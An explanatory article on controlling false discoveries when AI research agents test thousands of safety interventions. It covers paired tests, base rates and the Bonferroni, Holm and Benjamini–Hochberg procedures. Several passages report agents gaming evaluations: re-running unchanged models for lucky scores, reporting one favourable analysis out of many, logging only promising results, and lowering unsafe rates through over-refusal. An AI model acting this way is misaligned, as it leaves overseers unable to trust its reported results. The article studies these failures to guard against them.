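# Controlling false discoveries when AI agents test thousands of safety interventions

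## What an automated sweep tests and how chance produces winners

A false discovery is a test result that looks like a real effect but is due to chance. Each test carries a small risk of one, so the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of tests. Statisticians have studied this multiple-comparisons problem since the middle of the twentieth century, and it later became especially urgent in genetics, where one study may test thousands of genes. AI safety research has now reached a similar scale because AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision, can try hundreds of ways to make a model safer in the time a human team needs to try a few. Some of these attempts will appear to make the model safer but have no real effect.

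A *sweep* is a run in which agents test many interventions against the same safety metric. An *intervention*, or candidate, is a change to a model, its training or its prompt. The *safety metric* is a measured proxy for the safety people want, such as the share of unsafe answers a model gives on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts. In each round, an agent reads the results of earlier attempts, proposes a change, writes the code and trains the modified model. That model answers the benchmark prompts, and a scoring program or a second model marks each answer safe or unsafe. The agent then compares the unsafe rate with that of the baseline, the model without the change. If the rate is lower, the agent keeps the candidate, often as the starting point for its next proposal. Otherwise, it discards the candidate.

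Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran such a loop on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's beliefs). Their agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each failure was the highest-scoring of roughly 150, and the researchers warn that selecting it this way biases its score upwards.

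A candidate can beat the baseline by chance, because a benchmark score varies even when the model has not improved. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two causes. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Data noise arises because the benchmark is only one sample of possible prompts, and another sample of equal quality would have given a different score. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces prediction noise but not data noise. An agent that re-runs a candidate five times on the same prompts and sees a steady score has therefore learned nothing about the data noise.

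### Testing one candidate

The *null hypothesis* for a candidate is that it does not lower the expected unsafe rate across all prompts of the relevant kind. The *effect size* is the true change in that rate, in percentage points. The benchmark only estimates this change, and the *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate it for language model evaluations. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

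The candidate and baseline answer the same prompts, which allows a *paired comparison*. Each prompt scores +1 if the candidate was safe and the baseline unsafe, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 if both were safe or both were unsafe. The average score is the measured drop in the unsafe rate. Prompts that score 0 add no noise. If the two models disagree on a share d of n prompts, and the true effect is small, the standard error of the average is about √(d/n). With 1,000 prompts and disagreement on 10% of them, the standard error is √(0.10/1,000) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

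If the baseline gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts, ignoring the pairing and comparing the two unsafe rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts would raise the standard error from 1 point to about 1.8. Miller recommends pairing wherever practical, since it requires nothing extra.

Now suppose a candidate wins 65 of the 100 disagreements and loses 35, a measured gain of 3 points. If the intervention had no effect, each disagreement would be a coin flip. The *p-value* is the probability, on that assumption, of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. Here it is the probability of at least 65 heads in 100 flips, which is about 0.002. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this paired sign test to decide which modifications a self-improving agent may keep. The normal approximation, which replaces the coin flips with a bell curve,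 gives nearly the same p-value, 0.0013, because a gain of 3 points is three standard errors above zero.

A tester chooses a cutoff, conventionally 5%, before seeing the data and counts a candidate as a discovery if its p-value is below that cutoff. The test here is one-sided because only a drop in the unsafe rate counts as success. At the 5% level, a candidate must lower the measured unsafe rate by at least 1.645 standard errors, about 1.6 points.

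*Power* is the probability that a test detects an improvement of a stated size. Measured gains from a true 3-point improvement scatter around 3 with a standard error of 1, and about 91% land above 1.6, so the power is about 91%. Without pairing, it would drop to about 51%. In a similar case, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test takes about 970 questions. Many safety benchmarks are smaller. Those that Chen and colleagues used average around 200 test examples. On a single benchmark of that size, 10% disagreement would mean a standard error of 2.2 points and a power of only 38% against a 3-point improvement. This is not the power of their study, because their agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once.

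The disagreement rate matters as much as the number of prompts. An intervention that changes the verdict on 40% of prompts, some for better and some for worse, has twice the standard error of one that changes 10%, so it needs twice the gain to be distinguishable from chance. Sun and colleagues derive that the smallest gain their procedure can detect also grows with the square root of the disagreement rate.

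### Two thousand candidates

Suppose a sweep tests 2,000 interventions on the 1,000-prompt benchmark. Each candidate disagrees with the baseline on 10% of prompts, so each measured difference has a standard error of about 1 point. One hundred interventions truly lower the unsafe rate by 3 points. The other 1,900 are *null interventions*, which have no true effect on the unsafe rate. The *base rate*, the share of proposals that truly work, is 5%, though whoever runs the sweep would not know this. The example assumes for now that the tests are independent, even though real candidates share prompts and a baseline.

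Suppose the agents keep everything that passes the one-sided 5% test. On average the sweep ends like this:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly lowers the unsafe rate | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Does nothing | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 186 | 1,814 | 2,000 |

The 95 false discoveries are 5% of the 1,900 interventions that make no real improvement, and the 91 true discoveries are the 100 real improvements multiplied by the test's power. This means 51% of the discoveries are false. The number of false discoveries varies by chance from one sweep to the next, mostly between 76 and 114, but it could not plausibly fall near zero.

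A 5% cutoff sets the share of null interventions that pass, not the share of passing interventions that are null. The second share also depends on the tests' power and on how many of the tested interventions were null. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this kind of error first among its misinterpretations. It explains that a p-value assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. The mistake is common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misunderstandings of this sort in every group.

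The 51% chance that a listed candidate is null is an average, and the chance falls steeply as the measured gain rises. A candidate that barely clears the cutoff, at 1.6 points, has about a 92% chance of being null, because the 1,900 nulls produce far more gains of that size than the real improvements do. Above 3.4 points, the sweep would contain, on average, fewer than one null and about 34 real improvements. A stricter cutoff therefore helps, up to a point. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes self-organizing teams of research agents, uses the term "champion pollution" for what happens when agents promote anything that beats the current best score. It proposes accepting a gain outright only if it exceeds twice the measured noise between runs, and requiring a confirming second run for smaller gains. In the 2,000-candidate sweep, a cutoff at two standard errors would still let through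 about 43 nulls and 84 real improvements, so a third of the list would be null.

### Where false winners come from

Those 95 false discoveries are expected even if nobody makes a bad choice, because each of the 1,900 nulls has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, 14 nulls are enough to make at least one false discovery more likely than not.

It can be hard to establish how many tests an agent has run. An agent may try several metrics, analyses or random seeds (the numbers that fix the random part of a training run) for one candidate and report a single result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, classes this as p-hacking however the agent describes it, and notes that typical pipelines don't record the discarded comparisons. Two experiments suggest how much this can matter. In the simulations of *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents told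 that "the team needs one compelling, defensible finding" reported a p-value below 0.05 in nearly every analysis, far more often than the 5% expected by chance. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents neutral instructions and financial data with nothing to find. They reported success in 16–44% of the samples, depending on the agent, compared with 8% for a conventional test corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither experiment concerns safety research, and the second covers only one tool configuration, so the rates may not carry over.

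Picking the best candidate also inflates its apparent gain. If none of the 2,000 interventions worked, their measured gains would be 2,000 draws from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard error of 1 point, and the largest would average about 3.4 points. That is more than the true effect of any real improvement in the example. A gain that large would have a p-value of about 0.0003 if it were treated as the only candidate tested.

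| Null interventions tested | Expected number passing at 5% | Chance that at least one passes | Expected gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0 points |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | 3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | nearly 100% | 3.9 points |

The apparent gain of the best-scoring intervention with no real effect grows more slowly as attempts accumulate, so most of the inflation occurs within the first hundred attempts. Repeated runs of the same intervention also count as attempts. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 involved an agent re-running an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

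Adaptation to earlier results is harder to see. Suppose a null candidate scores 3 points above the baseline because its quirks happen to suit these 1,000 prompts. The agent keeps it and proposes a small variation. The variation shares most of those quirks and is tested on the same prompts, so it also scores about 3 points above the baseline. This looks like a replication, but it is the same luck counted twice. The variation's p-value is not valid, because the calculation assumes that the candidate was chosen without reference to the prompts used to test it. Sun and colleagues attribute this adaptive dependence to the reuse of prompts. They distinguish it from repeated testing and picking the best, which would produce false winners even if every round used fresh prompts.

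In practice, agents mistake noise for improvement and build on it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in agents' logs with the results the benchmark had recorded. On a task to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements beat the run's best result so far, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a false win. Re-running one configuration changed the outcome by more than most deliberate changes did. Building on false wins wastes effort even when the final winner is sound.

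Scoring the chosen candidate on enough new prompts removes all of these errors on average, so a null intervention that looked 3.4 points better will look about zero points better. New prompts don't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. An intervention that makes a model refuse half of all requests, including harmless ones, may well lower its unsafe rate on the old prompts and on any number of new ones. The null hypothesis is then false, rejecting it is correct, and more data will only make the p-value smaller. The problem is *proxy–target divergence*, a systematic difference between the change in the metric and the change in actual safety.

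## How often proposed interventions really work

In the 2,000-candidate sweep, 51% of the discoveries were false, but that figure depends on the base rate, which the example simply set at 5%. Call the base rate b and the significance level α. Nulls make up a share 1 − b of the candidates and pass with probability α. Real improvements make up a share b and pass with a probability equal to the test's power. The share of discoveries that are false is therefore

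false share = α(1 − b) / [α(1 − b) + power × b]

The table applies this to 2,000 candidates tested at the 5% significance level. The last column assumes a 200-prompt benchmark with 38% power instead of a 1,000-prompt benchmark with 91% power.

| Base rate | Real improvements that pass (91% power) | Nulls that pass | False share at 91% power | False share at 38% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 84% | 93% |
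| 5% | 91 | 95 | 51% | 71% |
| 30% | 546 | 70 | 11% | 23% |

With 91% power, a candidate that works is about 18 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't, so passing multiplies a candidate's odds of working by about 18. That is strong evidence, but if 1% of candidates work, the odds start at 1 to 99 and reach only about 1 to 5. About half of all candidates would have to work for the share of false positives among those that pass to be 5%.

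Someone who knew the base rate could choose the p-value cutoff accordingly. If 5% of proposed interventions work, keeping false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries requires a cutoff of about 0.0014, and the test would miss half of the real improvements. If only 1% work, the cutoff drops to about 0.00014, and the test would find only a quarter of the real improvements.

### Website experiments

Large websites have run enough experiments to estimate a base rate. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and compares a metric such as purchases. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) compiled published success rates, meaning the share of tested changes that each organization believes truly improved its main metric. They calculated the false share for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Only improvements count as successes, so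 α in the formula is 2.5%. The last column below recalculates the false share from the same success rates, using the running example's one-sided 5% level and 91% power.

| Company | Success rate | False share, Kohavi and colleagues | False share, running example's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 10% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| Booking.com | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 39% |

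Low power makes these figures much worse. At 20% power, Kohavi and colleagues put the false share for Airbnb Search at 59%.

They warn that companies count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates. Slides by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) show what the Microsoft figure counts. About a third of ideas produced a statistically significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third made the metric significantly worse. So 33% is the share of ideas that passed a test, which includes some false discoveries and leaves out real improvements that the test missed. In a comment on the authors' copy of the 2022 paper, Kohavi gives a correction:

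share of nulls = (power − share that pass) / (power − α)

In the running example, 186 of 2,000 candidates pass, or 9.3%, and the formula correctly gives (0.91 − 0.093) / (0.91 − 0.05) = 95% nulls. Assuming 80% power, it raises Microsoft's base rate from 33% to 39% and lowers Airbnb Search's from 8% to 7%. The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed power, which in practice differs from one idea to the next.

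The false-share formula treats every null as having exactly zero effect, but a third of the ideas did harm. A change that truly worsens the metric by two standard errors passes a one-sided 5% test only about once in 7,500 attempts, so the formula overstates the false share if many candidates are harmful.

### Re-tests in machine learning

Machine learning has no comparable record of success rates, but researchers have re-tested published improvements under equal conditions. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 changes to the transformer, the network design behind language models. Most brought no improvement. The researchers suggest this may be because a change helps only in the setting where its inventors tried it. Musgrave and colleagues (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-tested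 methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed large advances over several years, but the progress was marginal when every method was tested under the same conditions.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested 19 modifications, most of them newer, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations of the noise between training runs, seven were indistinguishable from it, and six were worse. Only two of the six improvements remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the cutoff stricter in proportion to the number of tests. One of those two then failed to train stably at 3 billion parameters. The success rate is therefore 32% before the correction, 11% after it, and 5% if a modification must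 also train stably at the larger size.

The evidence for even the 11% is weak, because Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three baseline runs. They compared those with three runs of the one modification that met every criterion and got a p-value of 0.0053. The same correction, applied to 19 tests, would raise this to 0.10, so the result would no longer be significant. However, seven modifications that scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters also did so at 3 billion, so some of the smaller gains may be real. These are weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations, because a baseline that scored low by chance would make all seven look good.

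An improvement can also be real but much smaller than its inventors claimed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, with the standard one, AdamW. Earlier papers had often claimed that new optimizers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When every optimizer was carefully tuned, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the claimed gain had come from weak baselines, since tuning a single AdamW setting in a widely used recipe made training up to twice as fast. An automated search had produced one of the ten optimizers, Lion, which trained about as fast as AdamW after tuning.

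These studies answer different questions. Several of the optimizers would count as successes if any speedup were enough, but few would if the speedup had to be large at the scale where companies train models. The running example leaves out this difference because every real improvement in it has the same 3-point effect. In a real sweep, effects would vary, so the base rate would depend on how large an effect has to be to count.

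### What research agents find

*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that generates research ideas, writes the code and runs the experiments. The system returned 19 discoveries, and reviewers judged 6 of them (32%) to be at least minimally sound and incrementally novel. That percentage is a rough guide to the share of discoveries that are true, although reviewers could also reject a sound result for lack of novelty. It is not a base rate, because the system had already selected the 19 from a much larger number of experiments. With only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 54%.

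The measured success rate also depends on how researchers count an agent's attempts. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents attempted each research task three times. Their best attempt occasionally matched or exceeded the best human result, but their average score fell well below the baseline on several tasks. On one task, the average was 31 and the best of three was 80. A success rate based on the best attempts would be a poor guide to what a typical attempt achieves.

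A gain can also hold on fresh data of the same kind and then shrink elsewhere. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents used 2006 data to improve a prediction program. The improvement was real for that year, since it held on 2006 data that the researchers had kept aside, but only about a third of it remained on 2007 data. Harder data don't explain the loss, because the original program scored slightly better on the 2007 data than on the 2006 data.

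This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that almost all controlled tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best agent's score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. But higher scores don't necessarily mean a higher base rate, because an agent can also raise its best score by trying more candidates.

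### Safety interventions

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often proposed safety interventions work. The nearest figures come from two week-long runs by Chen and colleagues, in which agents fine-tuned open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An automated auditor held adversarial conversations with each modified model, and a judge scored them on ten safety dimensions. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 submissions (34%) scored better than the original model on all ten dimensions, as did 141 of 227 (62%) on the larger one.

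These counts involve no significance test, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them, so many of the submissions probably changed the model's behaviour. An intervention with no effect would appear to improve all ten scores about once in a thousand attempts if the scores were independent, and about once in eleven if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5.

Even so, neither 34% nor 62% would be a safe guess for another sweep. Some submissions scored as safer because the model refused more requests, including harmless ones. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of the 90 on the larger. Agents also saw each other's results and built on the successful ones, so the submissions were not independent.

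The choice of baseline may matter most. The 34% and 62% come from comparing each submission with the untrained model, but many sweeps compare each candidate with the best one so far. By that standard, the base rate falls as the search goes on. After submitting the winner for each model, the agents made 41 more attempts on the smaller model and 112 on the larger one, none of which beat it. A sweep that used the best candidate so far as its baseline could start with a base rate above 30% and end with one near zero.

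The success rate also depends on how widely an improvement must hold. Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents develop defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and scored each team on a single benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on three other benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A small gain across several benchmarks may not carry over to other tests either. One method for reducing deception had a barely positive combined score but did worse than the untrained model in a conversational audit, scoring 8.1 against 7.5 on a ten-point scale where higher is worse.

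Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the alignment failures. For three of the seven failures, no idea improved every benchmark without a significant loss of general ability. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so these results are closer to a base rate for first attempts than to a fair comparison with agents.

A safety sweep could have a higher base rate of working interventions than tests on a mature website. Chen and colleagues chose models with substantial room to improve, whereas engineers may already have made the easy improvements to a search engine. A production model could also have few easy improvements left after extensive safety training. Because there is so little evidence, it makes sense to calculate the false share at several base rates, as in the first table, rather than relying on one.

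### Estimating the share of nulls from the sweep itself

The p-values from a sweep contain information about its base rate. A null with exactly zero effect is equally likely to produce any p-value between 0 and 1, while real improvements mostly produce small ones. Nearly all the large p-values therefore come from nulls, and their number reveals roughly how many nulls there are in total. The statistician John Storey proposed an estimator based on this idea in 2002. It counts the p-values above some value λ, often 0.5, among m tests:

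estimated share of nulls = (number of p-values above λ) / [m(1 − λ)]

In the running example, about 950 of the 1,900 nulls and almost none of the real improvements have p-values above 0.5. The estimated share of nulls is therefore 950 / (2,000 × 0.5) = 95%, which matches the true share.

That is the average result. In a single sweep of 2,000 independent tests, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so it would usually fall between 91% and 99%, which implies a base rate between 1% and 9%. Setting λ to 0.2 halves the standard error, but more real improvements then have p-values above λ and are counted as nulls.

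The method breaks down in several situations that are likely in a safety sweep:

- **Small effects.** If the 100 real improvements lowered the unsafe rate by only 0.5 points, about 31 of them would have p-values above 0.5. The estimated number of real improvements would drop from 100 to about 38.
- **Harmful candidates.** An intervention that makes the model less safe tends to produce a one-sided p-value close to 1. If 400 of the 1,900 nulls raised the unsafe rate by 2 points, the estimated share of nulls would be 114%. Analysts cap such estimates at 100%, which would suggest that nothing in the sweep worked.
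- **A shared baseline.** Suppose the baseline scored half a point too unsafe by chance. Every candidate would look half a point better, and the estimated base rate would jump from 5% to about 41%. Testing more candidates against the same baseline result would not correct this.
- **Missing or invalid p-values.** The estimator needs the failures as well as the successes. An agent that logs only promising results removes the large p-values and makes the base rate look higher. *AutoScientists* records candidates that fail a confirming run as near-misses, which helps, but the estimator needs every candidate. Results from candidates that an agent adapted to the benchmark also distort the estimate.

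Estimating the false share does not require a precise base rate. If the p-values are valid, the number of candidates tested and the number that pass are enough for a slightly pessimistic estimate. If all 2,000 candidates were null, the expected number of false discoveries would be 100, which is 54% of the 186 candidates that pass and close to the true share of 51%.

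## Correcting a fixed batch of tests: Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Three standard procedures set a p-value cutoff without requiring the base rate. Each takes a finished batch (a fixed number of candidates with one p-value each) and returns a list of discoveries. Bonferroni and Holm limit the *family-wise error rate* (FWER), the probability that the list contains at least one false discovery. Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) limits the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of the list that is false, counting an empty list as zero.

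### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni procedure divides the tolerated error probability α by the number of tests m. A candidate is a discovery if its p-value is at most α/m. With 2,000 candidates and α = 5%, the cutoff is 0.000025.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose m₀ of the m candidates are null. Each null has a probability of at most α/m of passing. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. This inequality is called the union bound, and it gives

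FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

In the running example, the bound is 1,900 × 0.000025 = 4.75%. The guarantee holds regardless of how the tests are related, even if every candidate answers the same prompts.

The Bonferroni cutoff is also stricter than necessary when some candidates are not null, because it divides α by m even though only the m₀ nulls can produce false discoveries. In 1979, Sture Holm published a procedure that partly corrects this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and every candidate before that point is a discovery.

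This is safe because, by the union bound, every null has a p-value above α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. When this holds, consider the point at which Holm's procedure reaches its first null. Everything it has accepted so far is a real improvement, and there are only m − m₀ of those, so at least m₀ candidates remain and the current limit is at most α/m₀. The null's p-value is above that limit, so the procedure stops without accepting it.

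Holm's first cutoff equals Bonferroni's, and every later one is looser. Holm therefore finds everything Bonferroni finds, under the same assumptions, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. In *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) reports an unproved conjecture that no procedure can improve on Holm's in every case without further assumptions.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed their procedure in 1995 as a way to control the FDR. The rule itself is older. *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010) traces it to work by Eklund in the early 1960s on a different testing problem. It works as follows:

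1. Choose the level α before looking at the results.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit kα/m.
4. Start with the largest p-value and move towards the smallest until one is at or below its limit.
5. Count that candidate as a discovery, along with every candidate that has a smaller p-value. If no p-value meets its limit, there are no discoveries.

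Statisticians call BH a step-up procedure because it begins with the weakest evidence, and Holm's a step-down procedure because it begins with the strongest. Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, while BH can accept a candidate that misses its own limit.

The table applies all three procedures at the 5% level to ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BH limit | Discovery under |
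|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all three |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | all three |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm and BH |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | BH |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | BH |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | BH |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
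| 9 | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

Bonferroni finds two candidates. Holm also finds the third, because 0.006 is below 0.05/8, but stops at the fourth. BH starts with the largest p-value and works down. Ranks 10 to 7 exceed their limits, but rank 6 meets its limit, so the top six are discoveries. This includes rank 5, even though its p-value of 0.028 is above its own limit of 0.025. An uncorrected 5% test would have accepted seven.

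BH accepts rank 5 because it evaluates the list as a whole. For a cutoff t, it estimates the false share of the list as m × t divided by the number of candidates that pass. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because it treats every candidate as null. BH picks the largest cutoff at which the estimate is no more than α. A cutoff of 0.029 gives 10 × 0.029 / 6 = 4.8%, which is acceptable. A cutoff of 0.028 gives 5.6% because fewer candidates pass, and a cutoff of 0.041 gives 5.9%.

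Real batches have similar gaps. Hemerik's example has 279 tests, each of whether one feature of a house helps predict its sale price. Bonferroni and Holm both select 36 features, and BH selects 58. Holm selects no more than Bonferroni because its limit rose only from 0.00018 to 0.00021 after the first 36 discoveries, and the next p-value was 0.00024.

Software usually reports these results as *adjusted p-values*. A candidate's adjusted p-value is the smallest α at which the procedure would accept it. In the table, rank 3 has an adjusted p-value of 0.048 under Holm and 0.02 under BH. Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value can't be interpreted by itself, because it depends on the other candidates in the batch. Hemerik also warns that the guarantee requires α to be fixed in advance, so an agent that chooses α after reading the adjusted values loses that guarantee.

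### Why BH controls the false discovery rate

The estimate of the false share does not by itself prove that BH controls the FDR, because BH uses the same p-values to choose the cutoff and to judge it. But when the tests are independent, the FDR is exactly α times the share of candidates that are null. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Ruodu Wang, 2022) gives a short argument for this based on changing one p-value.

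If we replace any one null candidate's p-value with 0 and run BH, the number of discoveries, k, depends only on the other candidates' p-values.

We now restore the true p-value. If it is at or below kα/m, the candidate is still a discovery and the list still has k members, because lowering a p-value that already passes does not change the list. If it is above kα/m, the candidate is not a discovery. A null's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the candidate is a discovery with probability kα/m.

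When the null is on the list, it makes up 1/k of it. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore

(kα/m) × (1/k) = α/m

The k cancels because a longer list of discoveries has a looser p-value threshold, but each null on it is a smaller share of the total. Adding the contributions of all m₀ nulls gives an FDR of m₀α/m.

In the running example, 95% of the candidates are null, so BH has an FDR of 4.75% at the 5% level and 9.5% at the 10% level. The proof relies on independence to treat k as unrelated to the null's own p-value. Candidates that share prompts break that assumption, although BH still controls the FDR under some forms of positive dependence. The FDR is an average over sweeps, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher or lower.

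### What the corrections cost

The table shows the average results for the 2,000-candidate sweep. The last column gives the number of prompts each candidate would have to answer for the procedure to find 80% of the real improvements.

| Procedure | p-value cutoff | Gain needed | Real improvements found | False discoveries | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 0.05 | 1.6 points | 91 | 95 | 690 |
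| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.000025 | 4.1 points | 15 | 0.05 | 2,700 |
| BH, 5% | 0.0013 | 3.0 points | 50 | 2.5 | 1,500 |
| BH, 10% | 0.0034 | 2.7 points | 62 | 6.5 | 1,300 |

Bonferroni removes nearly all the false discoveries, but also 85% of the real ones. A real improvement has a true gain of 3 points, so it passes only if chance adds at least another 1.06 points. Holm would do barely better. After 15 discoveries, its limit has risen only from 0.05/2,000 to 0.05/1,985, which yields about one extra improvement in every 25 sweeps. Holm helps much more when a large share of the batch passes at the first step, as two of the ten did in the earlier table.

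BH at 5% identifies more than three times as many real improvements as Bonferroni, but it also produces two or three false discoveries per sweep. Raising the level to 10% adds 12 more real improvements and four more false discoveries. BH at 5% uses only the p-values, yet its cutoff of about 0.0014 is close to what someone who knew the base rate would have chosen.

The candidate that won 65 of its 100 disagreements with the baseline (p-value about 0.002) would usually be a discovery in this sweep under BH at 10%, but not under BH at 5%. Under Bonferroni, it would have needed to win 71.

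More prompts can buy back the lost power. If a candidate disagrees with the baseline on a share d of the prompts and truly lowers the unsafe rate by δ, the number of prompts it needs for 80% power is

n = d × (z + 0.84)² / δ²

where z is the cutoff in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80% of real improvements clear it. Bonferroni's z is 4.06, so n = 0.10 × 4.90² / 0.03², or about 2,700. For BH, the cutoff itself moves. If 80% of the real improvements pass, there are more discoveries, and BH at 10% settles on a cutoff of about 0.0044, or 2.62 standard errors. It therefore needs only about 1,300 prompts.

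For the whole sweep, Bonferroni would require about 5.3 million scored answers from the candidates, compared with 2.7 million for BH at 10% and 2 million for the original 1,000-prompt benchmark. The extra answers add only evaluation work, because the candidates don't need to be retrained.

Both methods find far fewer real improvements on small benchmarks. With 200 prompts per candidate, Bonferroni would find about one real improvement every three sweeps, and BH at 10% would find about one per sweep. Because 100 of the interventions work by construction, these low counts would not mean that the interventions had failed.

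### How the cutoffs respond to the size of the batch

Bonferroni's p-value cutoff falls in proportion to the number of tests, but the gain that a candidate needs rises slowly. The reason is the shape of the bell curve. The probability that noise alone produces a gain of z standard errors falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), so each further step in z makes such a gain much rarer than the step before. Setting this probability equal to α/m and solving for z gives

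z ≈ √(2 ln(m/α))

For 2,000 tests, the approximation gives 4.6 instead of 4.06, which is too high, but it shows that the cutoff grows with the square root of the logarithm of m. The number of prompts needed depends on the square of z, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of m.

| Tests | Bonferroni cutoff in standard errors | Power with 1,000 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 91% | 690 |
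| 10 | 2.58 | 66% | 1,300 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 39% | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 19% | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 8% | 3,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 1% | 4,200 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests requires about 600 more prompts per candidate. A team that can enlarge its benchmark can therefore still use Bonferroni for a huge sweep, but a team with a fixed benchmark can't, because its power falls as the number of tests grows.

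BH's cutoff, by contrast, becomes looser as the batch contains more real improvements. *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* gives an equivalent definition of BH that shows why. For each cutoff t, plot the share of all p-values at or below t. BH uses the largest t at which this curve is at or above the line t/α. In a batch of pure nulls, the share is about t, far below the line, which is 20t at α = 5%. Real improvements add small p-values, which raise the left end of the curve, so it crosses the line further to the right, at a larger t.

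With 20 real improvements among the 2,000 candidates, BH at 5% would use a cutoff of about 0.00014 and find about 5 of the 20. With 600 real improvements, it would use a cutoff of about 0.012 and find about 460. Bonferroni would find 15% of the real improvements in both cases. If the base rate stays the same, a larger batch does not reduce the share of real improvements that BH finds. In a sweep of 20,000 candidates with 1,000 real improvements, BH would still find half of them, while Bonferroni would find 6%.

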